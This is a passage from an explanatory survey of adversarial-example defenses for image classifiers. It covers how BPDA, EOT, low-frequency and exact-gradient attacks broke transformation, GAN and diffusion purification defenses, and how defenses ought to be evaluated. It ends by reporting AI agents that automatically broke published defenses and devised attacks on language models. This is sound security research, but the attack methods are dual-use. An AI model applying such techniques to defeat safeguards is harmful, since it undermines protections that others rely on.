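PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to move an incoming image closer to the kind the model produces. BPDA with the identity was again enough to break PixelDefend. Defense-GAN replaces a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues first attacked it with a method called reparameterization, searching the generator's outputs for an image that was close to the original digit but that the classifier mislabeled. A perfect version of the defense would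 leave such an image unchanged, since the generator can already produce it. They found one every time, with an average perturbation only about 1.5 times what an undefended classifier required. The attack failed against the real defense, however, because the defense's search for the closest output was imperfect and changed the images. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of the digits, and some of the remaining robustness came from the flaws in the defense's search.

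### Adversarial training, with its gradients in plain view

Guo and colleagues had counted it against adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable from end to end. The method of Madry and colleagues depends on this property. It looks for network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where no entry of the perturbation δ may exceed ε. The inner maximization is an iterated gradient attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. Useless gradients would make the training attack weak, and the network would learn little from it.

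In 2018 this network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation of 0.031, although the attacker could compute all its gradients exactly. The attacks sometimes succeeded, but they did not contradict anything Madry and colleagues had claimed. Usable gradients let an attacker search efficiently, but the search can still fail if no adversarial image exists within the permitted distance. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The combination reached 80% accuracy under its designers' own attack but only 20% under BPDA, well below adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues thought this happened because the combined network had trained against a weak attack.

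They also pointed out that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet at the time, and that training against one measure of perturbation gave only limited protection under others. The difficulty with ImageNet has since eased. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, with an average accuracy of 46.69% when an attacker could change each value by up to 4/255. Their accuracy on clean photographs averaged 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture.

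Scores on CIFAR-10 have also risen well above the 2018 figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Madry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%. The best entry, a 2024 network adversarially trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.71%.

MeanSparse, a variant of that network with an extra processing operation added after training, at first appeared to do even better, with 75.28% accuracy, and Bunzel's 2026 survey lists it as the most robust model. When the attacker used BPDA to get past the added operation, MeanSparse's accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it.

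## What the attacker may know, and what counts as evidence

Guo and colleagues measured accuracies between about 30% and 71% under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 0% at a smaller perturbation. These results are compatible because the attackers had different knowledge. Guo and colleagues' attacker never knew the transformation, while Athalye and colleagues' attacker knew everything about it except the random draws. Whether the 0% result refutes the defense depends on which attacker the defenders claimed it would stop.

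### What the defenders had promised

Guo and colleagues arguably claimed less than Athalye and colleagues attacked. In their abstract, they claim that their best defense stops 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks, but they give no figure for white-box attacks. They considered even the gray-box test demanding, because an adversary in most practical settings has no direct access to the model. Their measurements were also sound, since Athalye and colleagues got similar results before running their own attack.

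But the paper also makes a broader claim. It invokes Kerckhoffs's principle against rival defenses, and it describes the ideal transformation as one that makes an attack difficult "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the transformation. The abstract attributes the defense's strength to randomness and non-differentiability, and non-differentiability can hinder only an attacker who knows the transformation. The claim about informed attackers was therefore central to the paper, and BPDA and EOT refuted it. The gray-box and black-box accuracies still stand, but they apply only to attackers who don't know the transformation.

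Athalye and colleagues confused matters slightly by writing that the defenders "do not succeed in white-box attacks", because Guo and colleagues hadn't tried any in this sense. After corresponding with them, Athalye and colleagues added a footnote conceding that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know everything about the quilting process.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and a private collection of patches might serve as one. But Guo and colleagues drew their patches at random from ImageNet's public training photographs, so an attacker could draw another million from the same photographs and average over quilts made from those patches. Neither paper reports testing this.

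Knowing about even a simple defense can help an attacker a lot. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes attacks on images of web-shop pages that AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA to get past it. The test set was small, but the uncertainty ranges (28–52% and 2–17%) don't overlap.

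### An attack without gradients

Chuan Guo, the first author of the defense, later helped show that an attacker could beat two of its baseline transformations without knowing the network or the transformation. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) attacked JPEG compression at quality 75 and color reduction to 3 bits, the settings from the 2017 paper. The attacker could only submit images and learn whether the classifier still returned the original label.

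They started from an existing method called the boundary attack, which begins with random noise that the classifier mislabels. At each step, the attack adds a little more random noise, moves the image slightly closer to the photograph, and keeps the result only if the classifier still gets it wrong. The perturbation shrinks as the attack proceeds, and the attacker can stop at any point with an adversarial image.

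Guo, Frank and Weinberger changed only the noise. Any image is a sum of cosine waves, from broad, smooth patterns to fine detail, and they built their noise from only the smooth ones. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 numbers to search instead of 150,528. Transformations such as JPEG mainly remove fine detail, so smooth perturbations should survive them. Random guesses also succeed more often in this smaller space. Even when they confined the Carlini–Wagner attack to these 2,352 numbers, it fooled an undefended network on every image, though with a mean squared error about 2.5 times as large.

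The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either transformation. The low-frequency version brought the mean squared error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. That is a typical change of 8 color steps, or a normalized L2-dissimilarity of about 0.06 for an image with a root-mean-square of 0.5. The perturbation was thus about six times as large as in Athalye and colleagues' white-box attack, but no larger than those in Guo et al.'s main comparisons.

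Guo, Frank and Weinberger didn't test TVM or quilting. TVM penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, and a smooth perturbation adds little to those differences, so TVM might well fail to remove it. Quilting's effect on a smooth perturbation is harder to predict.

### Five warning signs

An attack fails either because no adversarial image exists or because the attack is bad at finding one. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a bad attack, because a white-box attack that works properly shouldn't produce them.

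- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one. The iterated attack searches the same space more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. With the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, images made against a different network left 67% accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
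- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the photograph with a picture of something else.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none. The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the permitted distance.
- Allowing a larger perturbation doesn't raise the success rate. Every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so the attacker has only gained options.

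Guo and colleagues' results show two of these signs: TVM did worse against the fast gradient sign method than against the iterated version, and accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew. Their attacks were gray-box, so both signs probably appeared because the attacker didn't know the transformation, rather than because the search for adversarial images got stuck.

A defense can pass all five checks and still be weak, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may not catch every case.

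### Rules for testing a defense

Athalye and colleagues also gave three rules for testing, the first of which is to state a realistic threat model. A defender may keep some things secret, such as the network's weights, but the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Guo and colleagues' black-box tests fall short of this because their attacker made images against one network and could not try them on another. The threat model also should not limit the attacker's computing time. A defense is no more robust because finding an adversarial image for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

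Claims should also be specific enough to be proven false. A defender might claim 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.031, and anyone can test that. "Difficult to attack" can't be tested the same way because it gives no number. Guo and colleagues did better on the practical side, since theirs was one of only four defenses in the study with complete public code.

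Finally, the defender should try an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is complete by someone who knows how it works. If the defender then changes the defense, the old attack no longer counts as evidence, and the new version needs a new one. Athalye and colleagues compared an adaptive attack to held-out test data, which is only informative if nobody has tuned the system on it. The defender has the harder task of showing that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

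It is good practice to run many attacks, but the way a tester combines them matters. Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so the defense looks half robust. An attacker who tries both fools the classifier every time, and the accuracy is really 0%. The tester should therefore take the worst result for each image before averaging over images:

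(1/N) · Σₙ minₐ c(a, n),

where c(a, n) is 1 if the classifier still labels image n correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues reported their four attacks separately. For quilting in their last comparison, the lowest of the four accuracies was 30.51%. The combined accuracy can't have been higher than that, but the separate figures don't rule out 0%.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

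Researchers quickly adopted the advice about adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers had tried one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected from leading conferences, although almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks. Most of these defenses added no robustness at all. Every team of designers that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

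Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, unlike Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Some also chose a loss function that measured success poorly, so even a perfect optimizer could raise the loss without changing the label.

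Three of the thirteen are connected to the earlier dispute. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its stated aim is to make gradients useless to attackers, and it appeared two years after the paper on obfuscated gradients. ME-Net, which closely resembles TVM, drops random pixels and rebuilds the image from the others. Guo co-authored *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 method for detecting adversarial images.

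### Random transformations after 2018

Edward Raff and colleagues took random transformation much further in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT. It picks several transformations at random, gives each one random settings, and applies them in random order. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and changes of color. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against BPDA and EOT combined, and claimed it was 24 times as accurate as adversarial training under attack.

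That test was too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) found that BPDA's approximate gradients were ineffective against BaRT and had made it look more robust than it was. Their stronger attack used the exact gradients of the transformations. BPDA had worked against Guo et al.'s defense, but it needs a good approximation of the transformations, and a random chain that may swirl or zoom the image is much harder to approximate than JPEG compression.

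### Purifying images with diffusion models

Much of the recent work on cleaning images uses diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. This process is random and hard to differentiate, two properties that Guo and colleagues had recommended. Each step has a derivative, but ordinary backpropagation has to hold all the steps in memory at once.

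The original test avoided the memory problem by using approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes exact ones. Its program saves the image after each step and, on the backward pass, recomputes the steps one at a time. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. The table compares the paper's results with other estimates, including two collected in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025). All are for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in the main tests.

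| Test of diffusion purification | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, run by Du and colleagues | 86.08% |
| Original DiffPure test, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Later retest with full gradients and EOT | 46.84% |
| Exact gradients and EOT, Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| Attack with the random draws fixed | 16.8% |

A tester who ran only the kind of attack that broke TVM and quilting would have concluded that diffusion purification was an excellent defense. The identity function approximates JPEG compression well, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms, but it approximates diffusion models poorly because they change the image too much. Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean original, increasing the L2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6 in one test.

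On ImageNet, exact gradients reduced a purified ResNet-50 to 22% accuracy, compared with 40.93% in the original test, though Du and colleagues used only 100 photographs. They also tested an older type of purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps. With this purifier, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA with EOT and 6.08% under exact gradients.

Random defenses can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a tester stops at the first random draw that produces a wrong label, some of the successes are luck. The DiffAttack paper reported that its attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, judged each image on 50 fresh draws, and measured an accuracy of 61.57%.

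The 16.8% in the table comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which reopens the argument about what an attacker may know by fixing the random draws and giving them to the attacker. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove perturbations. Liu and Wei agree that randomness masks gradients and that EOT doesn't fix this, but they think part of the robustness is real, because the model moves nearby images closer together even when the draws are fixed. By Athalye and colleagues' convention, the attacker doesn't know the draws, so 42.75% is the fairer figure for a defender who makes new draws each time. That figure is only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. It is close to the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores on RobustBench,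 and far below the leaderboard's best.

Smooth perturbations work against diffusion models too. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, a low-frequency attack, left two standard diffusion purifiers with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes. The result therefore doesn't contradict claims about pixel changes of up to 8/255, but it shows that those claims leave out some effective attacks.

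Some researchers still test purification much as Guo and colleagues tested their transformations in 2017. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found purification highly effective against several kinds of perturbation. But the loss in their attack depends only on the classifier's output for the unpurified image, so the attack is gray-box.

Randomness can also support a proof. In randomized smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, the classifier labels many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added, and the most common label is the output. If that label has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, no attack can change the output with a perturbation whose L2 length is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

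### Can AI agents do the testing?

If every defense needs its own attack, testing takes a lot of expert time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) by asking AI agents to break published defenses. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world implementations and 87% of a set of versions that teachers had rewritten as easy-to-analyze exercises. The best single model on the real-world code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%.

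Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain the set-up in an earlier version of the paper. An agent gets a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on those images falls below half its accuracy on clean ones. The benchmark had 51 real-world implementations and 24 exercises. The best agent at that point, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable, but broke only 11. It never found a fix for obfuscated gradients. In one case, where a human expert would try BPDA, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step's gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which is useless as a direction.

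Even a score of 37% is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although breaks of some of these defenses had already been published. The scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because they date from 2025 and newer models have since replaced the models tested. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
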